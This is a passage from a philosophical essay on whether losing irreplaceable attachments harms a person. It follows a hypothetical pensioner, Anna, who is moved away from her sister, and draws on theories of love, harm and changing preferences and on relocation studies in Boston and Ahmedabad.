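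Quigley also asks whether people ought to have such attachments. His answer develops Cohen's idea that we should accept some things as given. Someone who is always ready to exchange her home or her husband for a better one is likely to be less happy than someone who enjoys what she has, even if most of the exchanges succeed. He suggests that a reasonable bias might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, but that a factor of three would be indefensible.

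Matthes argues that some objects are irreplaceable because they connect us with a past we can't visit. Jefferson's desk was in the room when he drafted the Declaration of Independence, which can't be true of any copy made later. In the same way, a father's ring can move his daughter when an identical ring from a stranger would not. Anna's notebooks were with her on the days they describe, but the replicas were not, so the deceived Anna has lost this connection even though she feels she still has it.

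But a thing's history doesn't always make it irreplaceable. If your great-grandmother's belongings matter because they were hers, several of them may be valuable in the same way. Matthes imagines a man who treasures every object he has ever dealt with because he mistakes differences between objects for differences in value. Anna might reasonably mourn the loss of her only photograph of her mother but not mind losing one of eleven pictures of the same picnic.

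### If the attachment could be removed

Imagine the housing service offers Anna a pill before she leaves. It is painless and has no side effects. After taking it, she will remember her sister and the notebooks perfectly well but won't care about them.

On Nebel's account, the pill does not remove the reason to preserve the friendship, because ending it would still be bad for the friendship. The pill itself would probably damage the friendship before the removal van arrived. On Matthes's account, the notebooks would still connect Anna with her past. But he holds that a thing's irreplaceability gives someone reason to refuse a substitute only if she has some other reason to value the original. Anna might therefore have no reason to refuse new notebooks, although she would be missing something worth caring about.

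Quigley has more difficulty with the pill, because it removes the pain of breaking the attachment. He can still say that a person who took such a pill whenever she moved would accept nothing as given and would probably be unhappy in the long run. But if Anna refuses the pill, she will surely do so for her sister or for what they have together, not to protect her own future contentment. Quigley recognises a similar problem when he says that people must lose sight of their reasons for accepting the given, because someone who kept them in mind would already be making the comparisons she was supposed to avoid. He may be right about the psychology, but his point suggests that pain is only part of what matters when someone is separated from her sister.

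### Trading up

Anna might say that she loves her sister for being funny, patient and loyal. If those are her reasons, why wouldn't she exchange her sister for a neighbour who is funnier, more patient and more loyal? Lau (2021) calls this the Trading Up Problem. *What Is this Thing Called Love?* contrasts love with a taste for chocolate. If you switch from Ghirardelli to Daskalidès because it tastes better, you still liked Ghirardelli yesterday. But if you left a new partner as soon as you met someone with more of everything you admired in them, people would doubt that you had loved your partner at all.

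One response is that Anna loves her sister simply for being who she is, whatever her qualities. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects, in a passage Matthes quotes, that saying "She is Jane" only identifies Jane with herself and gives no reason to love her. In *The Coherence of Love*, Soble adds that love isn't guaranteed to be constant or exclusive just because it doesn't respond to qualities. Anna's love could still end suddenly even if it isn't based on her sister's qualities.

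Another response is that a person only has to be good enough to be worth loving, and that nobody needs to compare her with others. Anna then has no duty to replace the person she loves with someone better. But if the new neighbour is good enough too, it isn't clear what Anna would lose by swapping them.

Kolodny himself argues in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that love consists in valuing a relationship, and valuing the other person as someone with whom one has it. Anna's reason for loving her sister is that the two of them have cared for each other for seventy years and still do. Anyone with such a relationship has reason to value it, but Anna has this one only with her sister. A wittier neighbour doesn't share that history with Anna, and neither does the replica, even though she seems to remember all of it. His view also explains why Anna would still have reason to love her sister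 if illness made her sister less patient and less funny.

Qualities can still play a part in love. Cholbi (2017) distinguishes what starts love from what sustains it. A person's qualities may attract us at first, but as the relationship develops we often come to love her less for them than for who she is. Anna presumably never chose her sister for her qualities, but she may well have chosen her choir friends for theirs.

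A shared past may not be enough to justify love. Wong, in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, builds on Kolodny's work and argues that love is justified when both people interpret their history similarly, understand the present similarly and anticipate a similar future for the aims that shape their identities. On this view, part of the loss is the future they expected to share. If Anna and her sister had always planned to look after each other in old age, the move ends that plan but leaves their seventy years of history intact. The condition may be too strict, though, because sisters can disagree for decades about their childhood and still be devoted to each other.

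Kolodny's answer rules out an immediate exchange, but it doesn't fully explain why Anna shouldn't trade one relationship for another. Suppose her new neighbour would become an even better companion than her sister after ten years. If Anna should simply have the most valuable relationships she can, she should put her effort into the neighbour. Avoiding this conclusion requires something like Cohen's claim that there is reason to keep a valuable thing even when a better one could replace it. The claim seems more convincing for relationships than for buildings, because being committed to a relationship partly means refusing to treat it as a placeholder for a better one.

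Matthes discusses evidence Dan Moller collected that widowed people tend to recover and remarry quickly. He comments that someone can have good reason to begin a new relationship without the dead person having been "replaced". Anna can be glad of her new neighbour in the same way.

### Other people as part of the self

Anna might say that she has lost part of herself. The psychologist Arthur Aron and his colleagues have studied what people mean by this. In a method they published in 1992, participants look at seven pairs of circles labelled "self" and "other" and choose the pair that best describes a particular relationship. The circles in the first pair barely touch, and those in the last overlap almost completely.

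People may just be choosing a picture they like, so an earlier experiment is more revealing. In 1991, Aron and his colleagues asked married people to rate how well various adjectives described themselves and their spouses. The participants then saw the adjectives again and had to decide quickly whether each one described themselves. They took longer when an adjective described only one spouse. For example, a shy man with an outgoing wife would tend to hesitate over "outgoing". Aron and his colleagues proposed that the delay occurs because people's mental representations of themselves and of those close to them overlap.

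This supports a psychological claim about how people represent themselves. It doesn't show that a wife is literally part of her husband, or that the overlap is good for him. The deceived Anna would presumably choose the same circles for the replica that she once chose for her sister, so the scale couldn't detect her loss.

Some philosophical traditions make a stronger claim, that relationships are part of what a person is. In their role-based interpretation of Confucian ethics, Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames hold that a person consists of the roles she lives, such as daughter, sister and neighbour, in relation to particular others, and that she has no self separate from them. The southern African idea of ubuntu is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people become persons gradually, by taking their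 place in a community. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, thought Menkiti's view gave the community too large a role, and that individuals also have capacities and rights of their own.

Kolodny can regard Anna as a complete person who has excellent reasons to value her sister, but Rosemont and Ames think there is no complete Anna apart from her sister and the others in her life. Their claim also goes further than Russell's. He defended the wider self as a practical way to think about how to live, whereas they hold that the move changes who Anna is, however she thinks about it.

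It is more plausible that Anna survives as a changed person than that a numerically different woman lives in the flat. If the woman were someone else, it would be hard to say that Anna herself was worse off there. But even if Anna survives, the relational views don't imply that her sister is irreplaceable. Someone who believes in ubuntu might expect a welcoming new community to restore much of what Anna has lost, and a Confucian might point out that she is still a sister and can still write letters. To explain why this particular sister matters, the relational views also need to appeal to something like the sisters' shared history.

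### Whether Stephen should be satisfied

One reader of Yudkowsky's story objected that if Stephen truly loves Helen, he should accept the machine's arrangement, because she will be happier and he wants her to be happy. The reader conceded that Stephen might still feel angry, grieve and want her back, but thought that two people who cared enough about each other's happiness would be happy with the result.

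The objection is right that love includes wanting the other person's good, but love usually also includes wanting to share a life with her. Suppose, very crudely, that we could score how far Stephen gets what he wants for himself and Helen as

S = a × (how well Helen's life goes) + b × (how much of it they share).

If a is large and b is small, a big enough improvement in Helen's life raises S even though Stephen never sees her. But he has still lost everything in the second term. Her happiness gives him all he wanted only if b is zero, but then he would have no wish to be with his wife, so he would be a poor model of true love.

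*Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* gives the example of two parents who give up their daughter Ada because they believe she would flourish more in another family. Doing so might break their hearts. Their decision shows that they want what is good for her, and their heartbreak shows that they also wanted to bring her up themselves. It would be strange to say that they would mind less if they loved her more.

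The objection also assumes that Helen's good is the same as her happiness. If her marriage and her life with her family are part of her good, then the machine has taken something from her too, and Stephen can object to the arrangement for her sake. Someone who thinks wellbeing is only pleasant experience will reject this reply, but the point about sharing a life does not depend on it.

### Attachments that are better lost

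If attachments give people reasons to keep what they have, those attachments can also protect arrangements that ought to change. Quigley discusses people who grow attached to life in the suburbs, which turns out to be bad for the climate and for the fair distribution of wealth. They may have done nothing wrong in becoming attached, and losing their way of life harms them, but justice may still require that loss. Likewise, if Anna lives alone in a large home in public housing while families wait for one, her forty years there are a reason to let her stay but may not entitle her to.

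People can also value irreplaceable things too much. Matthes quotes the diplomat and author Harold Nicolson, who wrote in 1944 that he would not hesitate to save St Mark's even if it meant the death of his sons. Nicolson reasoned that the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable, but he seems to have wrongly counted his sons as replaceable.

A more serious worry is that calling relationships irreplaceable could encourage someone to stay in an abusive one. A woman may have thirty years of shared history with a violent husband and choose the most closely overlapping circles on Aron's scale. Neither fact shows that the marriage is good for her. Nebel's account allows for this because it requires a thing to be worth caring about for its own sake. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, he says, but that gives nobody a reason to preserve it. Kolodny's answer to the trading-up problem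 also applies only to relationships that are worth valuing. Leaving may still hurt, because the woman was attached to her husband and her home, but on balance she may be far better off.

Other relationships do no harm but leave a person with very little. If Anna spent every evening with her sister only because nobody else in the street would talk to them, moving to a city with choirs and talkative neighbours could give her much of what she had been missing. She would still lose her sister's company, but it would be a mistake to oppose the move on the grounds that familiar relationships are always better than new ones.

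Anna gets a warmer flat, but her sister loses a neighbour and the choir loses an alto. Although Anna agreed to the move, it's quite possible that nobody asked her sister, who has lost just as much of their life together.

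## Harm to someone who ends up happier

Ten years after the move, Anna is 82. Her first year in the flat was miserable, but since then she has been more cheerful than she was in the old house, and she says so whenever the housing service rings. The service might conclude that the move did her no harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, the service is right if she is no worse off than she would have been without the move. Hanna (2015), who defends the account in *Harm*, takes "without" to mean in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen, which is the one otherwise most like ours. So to find out whether the service is right, we have to estimate how well Anna's life would have gone if she had stayed at home and compare that with how well it has actually gone.

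### Ten years in numbers

Suppose each year of Anna's life gets a score out of 100. In the old house she would have had ten years at 60. In the flat she had one year at 40 and nine at 65.

Stay: 10 × 60 = 600

Move: 40 + (9 × 65) = 625

She is 25 points better off, so the move did not harm her overall. That result depends on how long she lives. After a year in the flat she was 20 points behind, and she drew level only at the end of the fifth year, when both totals were 300. If she had died at 75, the move would have harmed her overall.

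Whether the move harmed Anna also depends on what the scores measure. If they record only how she felt, and hedonism is true, the sum leaves nothing out. But suppose that living beside her sister was a constitutive good, worth something to her each year on top of the pleasure it gave her. At 5 points a year, staying would have come to 650, and the move has harmed her by 25. The break-even value is 2.5 points a year, which is low for living beside a sister. The mistake would then lie in treating her total mood score as her wellbeing, not in the comparative account, which works with any theory of wellbeing.

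She may still have lost something even if 625 is the right total. Hanna adapts a list from the philosopher Ben Bradley, on which an event is a pro tanto harm to someone if it is bad in itself for her, causes something that is, or prevents something that would have been good in itself for her. The move caused a year of grief, so it was a pro tanto harm by this definition. If her sister's company was a constitutive good, the move also harmed her by preventing ten more years of it.

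### What would have happened otherwise

The comparative account has trouble with cases where someone merely fails to benefit another person. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him by changing his mind, which Bradley finds implausible. The account would also seem to imply that an official harmed Anna by planning to pay her train fares to visit her sister and then letting a colleague talk them out of it.

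Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harms Robin, if only a little. He points out that the Joker harms Robin only by getting Batman to change his mind, so it would be odd to call the Joker's act harmful but not Batman's. But he denies that every benefit Batman withholds is a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which the idea never occurred to him, and Robin wouldn't get the car there either. Hanna suspects that people resist his conclusion because they call an act harmful more readily when they think it wrong. His explanation seems right about the official, who may have done nothing wrong even though Anna sees less of her sister because of him.

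Preemption is harder to deal with. Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems to harm him, even though it doesn't make him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Hanna answers that the heart attack is a pro tanto harm but not an overall one, because it is painful and belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. This answer is reasonable for a death that was coming anyway, but it works less well when the person who does the harm is also the reason the alternative is worse.

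In a case that Bradley takes from Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, Phil, in anger. Without the anger management techniques he has been learning, Knight would have dismembered him. The comparative account implies that the choking benefits Phil overall. The housing service could excuse itself in the same way. Suppose it would otherwise have sent Anna to a hostel, where she would have scored 30 a year. Moving to the flat then leaves her 325 points better off, and the service could make this benefit look larger by planning a worse alternative.

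Hanna therefore proposes a different comparison for free acts. We should ask how Phil would have fared if Knight hadn't freely tried to hurt him at all, since the wish to hurt Phil explains both what Knight did and what he would otherwise have done. By the same reasoning, we should compare Anna's life in the flat with her life if the service had left her at home. The proposal assumes that people who act freely could have done otherwise, which some philosophers deny. Others would revise the account differently. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* blames the problem on judging every act by the same criterion, and argues that only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that philosophers have overlooked the real significance of such cases. While the dispute continues, anyone assessing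 Anna's move can at least reject a comparison that depends on what the service would otherwise have done to her.

### Gold dropped on an island

Seana Shiffrin's objection is more fundamental, because it applies even when everyone agrees on the baseline and the numbers. In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), she imagines a rich man who flies over an island and drops a hundred cubes of gold bullion on people who don't need money. He has no other way to deliver the gold, and he takes care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man she calls Unlucky.

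Unlucky may well be better off overall once he has sold the gold and his arm has healed, but Shiffrin still thinks the rich man did something morally problematic. A rescuer may break a drowning woman's arm to pull her out of the water, because he is saving her from a greater harm. But it would be wrong to break an unconsenting person's arm to give her a "pure benefit", an improvement that doesn't consist in removing or preventing harm. Shiffrin's examples include twenty extra IQ points and a supernormal memory. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), she restates the underlying idea that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing comparable benefits, and often more than providing greater ones.

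Anna's flat gives her benefits of both kinds. If her stairs were likely to break her hip, the service was protecting her from a greater harm, and on Shiffrin's view it might have been entitled to act without her consent if it could not ask her. If the house was safe and the flat only raised her from 60 to 65, the gain was more like the gold, but a single total would not show this difference.

One reply is that Unlucky would have agreed to the risk if the rich man had been able to ask. *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, which discusses Shiffrin's case in a debate about whether it is wrong to have children, rejects this reply. Guessing at someone's consent seems acceptable to avert a greater harm, but not to confer a pure benefit that comes with a serious injury. Parents do make teenagers stay in and study for the sake of a better career, but that burden is slight. The reply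 is of little use to a housing service anyway, because the service can ring Anna and ask.

Shiffrin also thinks that a harm is a condition seriously at odds with a person's will, regardless of how the person would otherwise have fared. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that you would harm an unconscious man by breaking his arm, even if you restored it before he woke. He also considers a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence and average ambitions. Nothing in her condition now conflicts with her will, but the injury has plainly harmed her. The adapted Anna is in a similar position if her wants have shrunk to fit what she has left, so her lack of inner conflict can't show that she lost nothing.

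One can accept the verdict about the island without accepting this account of harm. Hanna stresses that the comparative account is about what makes events harmful and leaves open how strong our reasons are to avoid causing harm. Its defenders can therefore say that the gold benefited Unlucky overall, that the broken arm was a pro tanto harm, and that the rich man had no right to impose it. This seems the best way to describe the case. This description doesn't show that harms always matter more than benefits of the same size, and *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* argues that such a general asymmetry is difficult to defend.

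### How long people take to recover

Anna's sum is based on the assumption that she recovers after one year. Nobody has followed a large group of people in exactly her position, but psychologists have studied what happens to people who lose a husband or wife.

Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, used a German survey that asked more than 24,000 people about their life satisfaction over 15 years, during which several hundred were widowed. On average, the widowed people's satisfaction fell sharply and took roughly seven or eight years to return to about its earlier level. Their responses varied widely, and those who reacted most strongly were often still far below their starting point years later.

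A recovery as slow as that would reverse Anna's result. If her score rose evenly from 40 in the first year to 65 in the ninth and then stayed there, her ten years in the flat would total 537.5, compared with the 600 she would have had at home. Real recoveries tend to be fastest at the beginning, so this exaggerates the shortfall, but the answer still depends heavily on how quickly she recovers, which nobody knows on the day of the move.

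Other studies found better outcomes after bereavement. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark and colleagues analysed twenty waves of the German survey and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to widowhood, though they found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. In *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (2002), Bonanno and colleagues used interviews with 205 older Americans from before their spouses died and from six and eighteen months afterwards. Nearly half showed little depression at any stage, while about one in six developed lasting grief.

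The choice of measure makes a great difference, however. Infurna and Luthar (2017), in *The Multidimensional Nature of Resilience to Spousal Loss*, studied 421 widowed Australians. About two thirds counted as resilient on life satisfaction, but only about a fifth did on negative emotion, and only 8 per cent did on all five measures. A widow may therefore say she is satisfied with her life while feeling sad or anxious much more often than before. The housing service asks Anna only how satisfied she is, the measure on which people seem to recover best.

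These findings don't fully apply to Anna. Her sister is alive and can telephone, which should make the loss easier to bear. But Anna has also lost her house and choir, which widows usually keep.

### Whether recovering quickly shows that we didn't matter

In "Love and Death" (2007), Dan Moller finds the evidence of resilience disturbing. Most people hope to be important to those who love them. If something is important to a person's life, losing it should make that life noticeably worse. Yet many widowed people are functioning well within months, and some soon find another partner who fills much of the same role. This suggests that we matter less to one another than we thought, just as a goalkeeper can't have mattered much to a team that concedes no more goals than before after he leaves.

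The argument seems weakest in its comparison with the goalkeeper. A team keeps a goalkeeper to stop goals, so his effect on the score is a good measure of his importance to the team. But Anna didn't value her sister as a way to stay cheerful, so her mood isn't a good measure of her sister's importance to her. That importance showed in what Anna did when they lived next door, such as sitting up with her sister when she was ill, and it may still show in what Anna would give to have her back. Similarly, a man who gets used to losing an arm recovers much of his good mood, but this doesn't mean the arm was of little use to him.

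Still, Moller has a point against people who want to be indispensable. It isn't admirable for someone to hope that his wife could never enjoy life without him, and she probably could.

Moller's other worry is more persuasive. He thinks people who recover quickly can lose sight of how much they have lost. Berislav Marušić raises a related puzzle in "Do Reasons Expire?" (2018). His mother's death gave him a reason to grieve, and she is still dead, but his grief has faded. If the reason hasn't changed, it is hard to see how it can be right to stop. One answer is that grief is also a way of coming to terms with a loss, and a person can finish doing that while the loss remains. The adapted Anna is an example. She still knows exactly what is missing, and it would be a mistake to treat her recovery as evidence against her.

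### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference. Elster thinks a person's wants shrink in this way without her noticing, whereas someone who follows Epictetus's advice about the jug deliberately trains herself to want less.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by how content people say they are. Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and that their modest wishes make their situation look better than it is. He cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the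 widows, although the widows were probably in no better health. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of what women must put up with.

Neither example is much like a pensioner who has come to like her central heating. Most people's tastes adjust to their circumstances to some extent, and if we distrusted all such adjustments, we would have to doubt the happiness of nearly every happy immigrant. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) therefore uses a narrower definition. It covers preferences that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably change in better ones. Khader also warns outsiders against assuming that deprived people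 can't see their own interests, because a woman who accepts a bad arrangement may knowingly be making the best of her options. On Khader's definition, Anna's liking for the flat is harmless, but a loss of all desire for company might qualify if it came about because nobody in the new city would talk to her.

To tell shrunken wants from ordinary learning, it helps to imagine offering Anna her old life back, with the house empty, her sister still next door and the move already paid for. If she starts packing at once, she has only been putting up with the flat. If she declines, her reasons matter. She might mention things she has discovered by living there, such as how much she enjoys the library downstairs, which would have been good reasons even if the house had been available all along. Or she might say that her sister was always difficult and the choir never any good, though she said nothing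 of the kind in forty years. The second answer sounds like the fox calling the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. A fox who had tasted the grapes and found them sour would still refuse them if someone brought him a ladder. Elster similarly thinks that what people learn from experience doesn't reverse when their old options return.

The test can go wrong. Anna may refuse because she is 82 and dreads another move, or because she doesn't want to leave a new friend. She may also be mistaken about what she would do. And the test only shows where her present preference came from. If she learned to love the flat by living in it, she genuinely likes it, but she has still lost her sister's company.

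### Which Anna's preferences count

Even if nobody has come to want less, the move may change what Anna cares about. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, asks how to compare two lives when a person would judge them differently depending on which she was leading. For example, a philosopher might choose between a post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, knowing he will prefer whichever life he picks.

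Anna's case could be stranger than that. In the table, a positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is neutral.

| | Her attitude to life at home | Her attitude to life in the flat |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays | 0 | −2 |
| If she moves | 8 | 6 |

Moving makes Anna rate everything more highly, perhaps because she is sleeping better. But she prefers being at home whether she stays or moves. She rates home at 0 and moving at −2 if she stays, and home at 8 and moving at 6 if she moves.

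Two plausible principles now conflict. One is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. By this principle, life in the flat is good for Anna and life at home isn't, so home can't be the better life for her. The other is that if she would prefer home whichever life she led, home is better for her.

Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences. He compares the attitude Anna would have towards her life at home if she led it with the attitude she would have towards her life in the flat if she led that. The scores are 0 and 6, so on his view life in the flat is better for her. To support this, he describes someone who would detest both of two lives if she led the first, and love both equally if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them either way. If only her preferences counted, the two lives would be equally good for her, although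 she would hate leading the first and love leading the second.

That example is convincing, but the result for Anna is harder to accept. It implies that moving is better for her even though she would say, whether she moved or stayed, that she would rather be at home. Bykvist answers a similar worry by saying that a person's attitude to her life as a whole already takes account of any regret she feels. That is partly right, but his method also favours anything that makes a person easier to please, which would give a system that optimised Anna's preferences an incentive to change them. Bykvist limits this problem by assuming that the attitudes he counts are rational, autonomous and authentic, so the result for Anna depends largely on whether hers are.

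The alternative is to give some weight to what Anna wanted before she left. Bykvist rejects judging a life by the attitudes someone would have had if she had never led it, but Anna actually had her earlier plans. His model doesn't cover her case because he assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each life, and he says that conflicts between preferences at different times need separate treatment.

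Bykvist's distinction between conditional wants and ideals helps with such conflicts. A conditional want applies only while the person still has it. Anna may have wanted to sing on Thursdays only for as long as she enjoyed singing, so if she has gone off it, giving it up doesn't frustrate that want. Someone whose ideal is honesty, however, wants to be honest in later life even if she will have stopped caring about it by then. Similarly, if Anna wanted to look after her sister in old age whether or not she would still feel like it, her present contentment doesn't cancel that wish. It seems reasonable to let the later Anna decide whether she likes the flat, but to count the earlier Anna's unconditional wishes when we ask whether the move harmed her.

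### Whether the years can be added up

It is hard to say when the failure of that wish harmed her. The earlier Anna lived happily next door to her sister, and nothing that happened later can have made those years worse. The later Anna has other plans, which are going well. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, thinks that such a failure can make a person's life less good for her without making her worse off at any moment. A life in which someone achieves her ambition may be better than one in which she drops it for another, even if she is equally well off at every moment of both.

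His argument begins with two lives that contain the same amounts of wellbeing in opposite orders. One starts with deprivation and ends in a peaceful retirement, and the other starts with a blissful childhood and ends in misery. Most people think the life that improves is better, which is inconsistent with the view that a life's value is the sum of the wellbeing in its moments.

Velleman thinks the order matters only because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose you have ten bad years of marriage followed by many happy ones. In one version the marriage matures, and the bad years become the foundation of what follows. In the other you divorce, remarry happily and regard the first ten years as wasted. The two versions could be equally pleasant from day to day, but you might reasonably wish the first marriage had worked out.

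This idea gives reasons both for and against Anna's move. Her scores in the flat rise from 40 to 65, whereas at home they would have stayed at 60, so anyone who prefers an upward trend has another reason to favour the move. But she and her sister had been preparing for an old age together, and the move made those preparations the beginning of something that never happened. New neighbours can keep her score at 65 without changing that. She might still redeem some of the loss. Velleman remarks that if only the total mattered, someone invited to learn from a tragedy could reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." Anna's bad first year would be more than just a bad year if it taught her how to befriend other newcomers and she spent the next nine years doing so.

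*Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, by Raibley, describes how Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley reject this kind of value and defend the hedonist's simple sum of pleasures and pains. They can say that people who prefer the improving life have missed some difference in pleasure between the two lives, or are confusing a better story with a better life. The second suggestion has some force, since we do enjoy stories in which hardship leads to something good. It is less plausible about the marriages, because a woman who wishes her first marriage had worked out isn't wishing for a better story.

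Other philosophers try to explain Velleman's examples without accepting his conclusion. As Raibley explains, Dale Dorsey thinks that achieving a long-term aim is good for a person, although its value can't be assigned to any one moment. If such achievements are counted, the ordinary sum works again, but Anna's total would need an entry for the old age that she and her sister had planned. Joshua Glasgow thinks that falling from a high level of wellbeing to a low one is bad in itself, so Anna's drop from 60 to 40 would count for more than the 20 points she lost that year. Someone who distinguishes a person from her life, as Kagan does, could accept Velleman's claims about Anna's life and still use the sum for Anna's own wellbeing.

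Dorsey's proposal seems enough to explain why the broken plan matters. But Velleman would object to giving it a numerical value. He thinks there may be some turns in a life that no amount of momentary wellbeing can make up for. If so, there is no figure, such as 2.5 points a year, at which Anna's gains and losses balance. He may be wrong, since people do give up shared plans for better health or a warmer home, and not all of them are confused. Either way, the housing service couldn't discover the loss by scoring each of her years separately, however accurately. It would have to ask Anna what she and her sister had been planning.

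## Evidence from people who were relocated

Nobody can observe the ten years Anna would have had at home, so comparing moving with staying always involves a guess. Researchers who study relocation base that guess on neighbours who stayed, people who applied to move but lost the lottery, or the movers' own lives before they left. How far we can trust a study depends largely on how closely these resemble the lives the movers would have had if they had stayed. What the researchers measured also matters, because income, health and contact with friends are at best parts of wellbeing.

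### Grief in Boston's West End

In 1958 the Boston Redevelopment Authority began to demolish 48 acres of the West End, a crowded and mainly Italian American neighbourhood next to Massachusetts General Hospital. The clearance displaced about 2,700 working-class families to make way for expensive flats. Erich Lindemann, the hospital's chief of psychiatry, had studied grief among survivors of a nightclub fire and saw a chance to learn how a whole community copes with loss. *Remembering the West End* (Ramsden and Smith, 2017) describes his team's methods. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the neighbourhood for eight months before the residents had to leave. Marc Fried, a social psychologist, directed the research, which combined surveys with long interviews in people's homes before and after the move.

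Fried published the best-known result in "Grieving for a Lost Home" (1963). His interviewers asked people how they had felt after leaving, and how they felt when they saw or heard that their old building had been torn down. From their answers, Fried judged that 46 per cent of 250 women and 38 per cent of 316 men had a fairly severe grief reaction or worse. About a quarter of the women said they still felt sad or depressed two years later.

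Asking people about the demolition of their homes encourages sad answers, and Lindemann had chosen to study the clearance because he expected a crisis. The study also lacked a comparable group of Bostonians who kept their homes, so it can't show how much of the sadness two years later people would have felt anyway. The authorities often failed to find families suitable housing, so some of the unhappiness may have been about the new housing.

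Still, grief is suffering, and we can count it as a pro tanto harm without a control group. The study doesn't show whether the West Enders were worse off overall. It also doesn't show whether the lost neighbourhood was good for them in itself, because a hedonist would expect the same grief.

The team's observations of what people had lost are at least as useful as the percentages. Fried thought that for working-class West Enders, home included the street where they met their relatives and friends, so a family that got a better flat had recovered only part of its home. The city had classed the area as a slum in 1953 using physical standards for housing quality, sanitation and occupancy, which did not measure the state of the community. Gans objected that the area was a stable and healthy community with some dilapidated buildings.

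### A lottery for better housing

A lottery in the Indian city of Ahmedabad provides the comparison that Boston lacked. *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?* (Barnhardt, Field and Pande, 2015) studies 497 women who rolled cheap cigarettes, called beedis, mostly at home in the city's slums. In 1987 their trade union drew 110 winners at a public gathering. Each could rent a new house 7.5 miles from the city centre for less than half of what the losers later reported paying on average. The winners got their keys in 1993. Fourteen years later, in 2007, the researchers surveyed 443 of the women or their relatives.

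The random draw matters because people who choose to move usually differ from people who stay. They may be more ambitious or less close to their families. If movers later see little of their relatives, the move may have caused this, or weak family ties may be part of why they were willing to go. With a random draw, winners and losers start with the same ambitions and ties on average, so a later difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from winning. The two groups did look alike in 1987 in nearly every respect. By chance, a smaller share of the winners were Muslim, so the researchers checked their results with and without adjusting for religion and caste.

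To keep this advantage, one has to compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never used the prize. That dilutes any effect of living in the new colony. About 66 per cent of the winners' families moved in, but so did 6 per cent of the losers', which means that winning raised the share by 60 percentage points. If winning affected people only by getting them to live there, then for the families it induced to move

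effect of living there = (winners' average − losers' average) ÷ 0.60.

For example, the winners' grown-up children lived about 0.66 miles farther from their mothers than the losers' did, and dividing by 0.60 gives 1.1 miles. The assumption isn't quite right, since some winners made money by illegally selling or renting out their houses, but the result gives an idea of the scale.

The winners ended up with better housing, such as sturdier walls and private toilets, but their household incomes, health and children's schooling were no better than the losers'. The winners were also less likely to have anyone they could borrow from or lend to (about 84 per cent, compared with 93 per cent), and they had known the person they relied on for about three years less. After a disaster such as the 2001 earthquake, the losers received an average of 71 rupees from people they knew, and the winners practically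 nothing. But the winners were about twice as likely to have worked with their neighbours on a shared project such as gutters or a temple.

Barnhardt and her colleagues conclude that isolation was the main cost of the move. The figures on borrowing support this less well than they seem to, because 94 per cent of the winners still living in the colony had someone to borrow from or lend to, about the same as the losers. The figure was lower for winners who had left the colony (84 per cent) and for those who never moved in (72 per cent). The researchers acknowledge this exception and suggest that the residents' contacts may be less valuable because fewer of them share the residents' caste. Nobody assigned the winners to stay or leave, so the comparison among them may mislead. But the greater distance from grown-up children looks like firmer evidence of isolation, because it was largest among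 the women who stayed.

The survey had no question about happiness or life satisfaction. The researchers call the loss of social ties a loss of welfare mainly because of what the winners did with their houses.

### What leaving reveals

Of the winners, 34 per cent never moved in, and another 32 per cent moved in and later left. This is surprising because the women had campaigned for the houses, and most of them worked at home, so they had less reason than other people to mind the distance. But they didn't know where the houses would be when they entered the draw.

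Those who never came had changed their minds after learning the location, and those who left had tried living there. If what is good for someone depends on her informed preferences, the decision to leave is better evidence than the decision to apply. Among those who left and gave a reason, 76 per cent named some aspect of isolation. Some described loneliness, and one husband complained that nobody invited them to functions any more. For others, the problem was distance from work or medical care. One woman's husband had to cycle for an hour to work, and another's son had a dangerous fever in a place with no proper doctor.

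The size of the subsidy that people gave up doesn't measure how much they valued friends and family. Many of them made some money by selling the house or renting it out, although the buyer or tenant couldn't acquire the legal right to stay in it. Their choice shows only that they preferred living in the slum, near jobs, doctors and relatives, plus whatever money they got for the house, to living in the colony.

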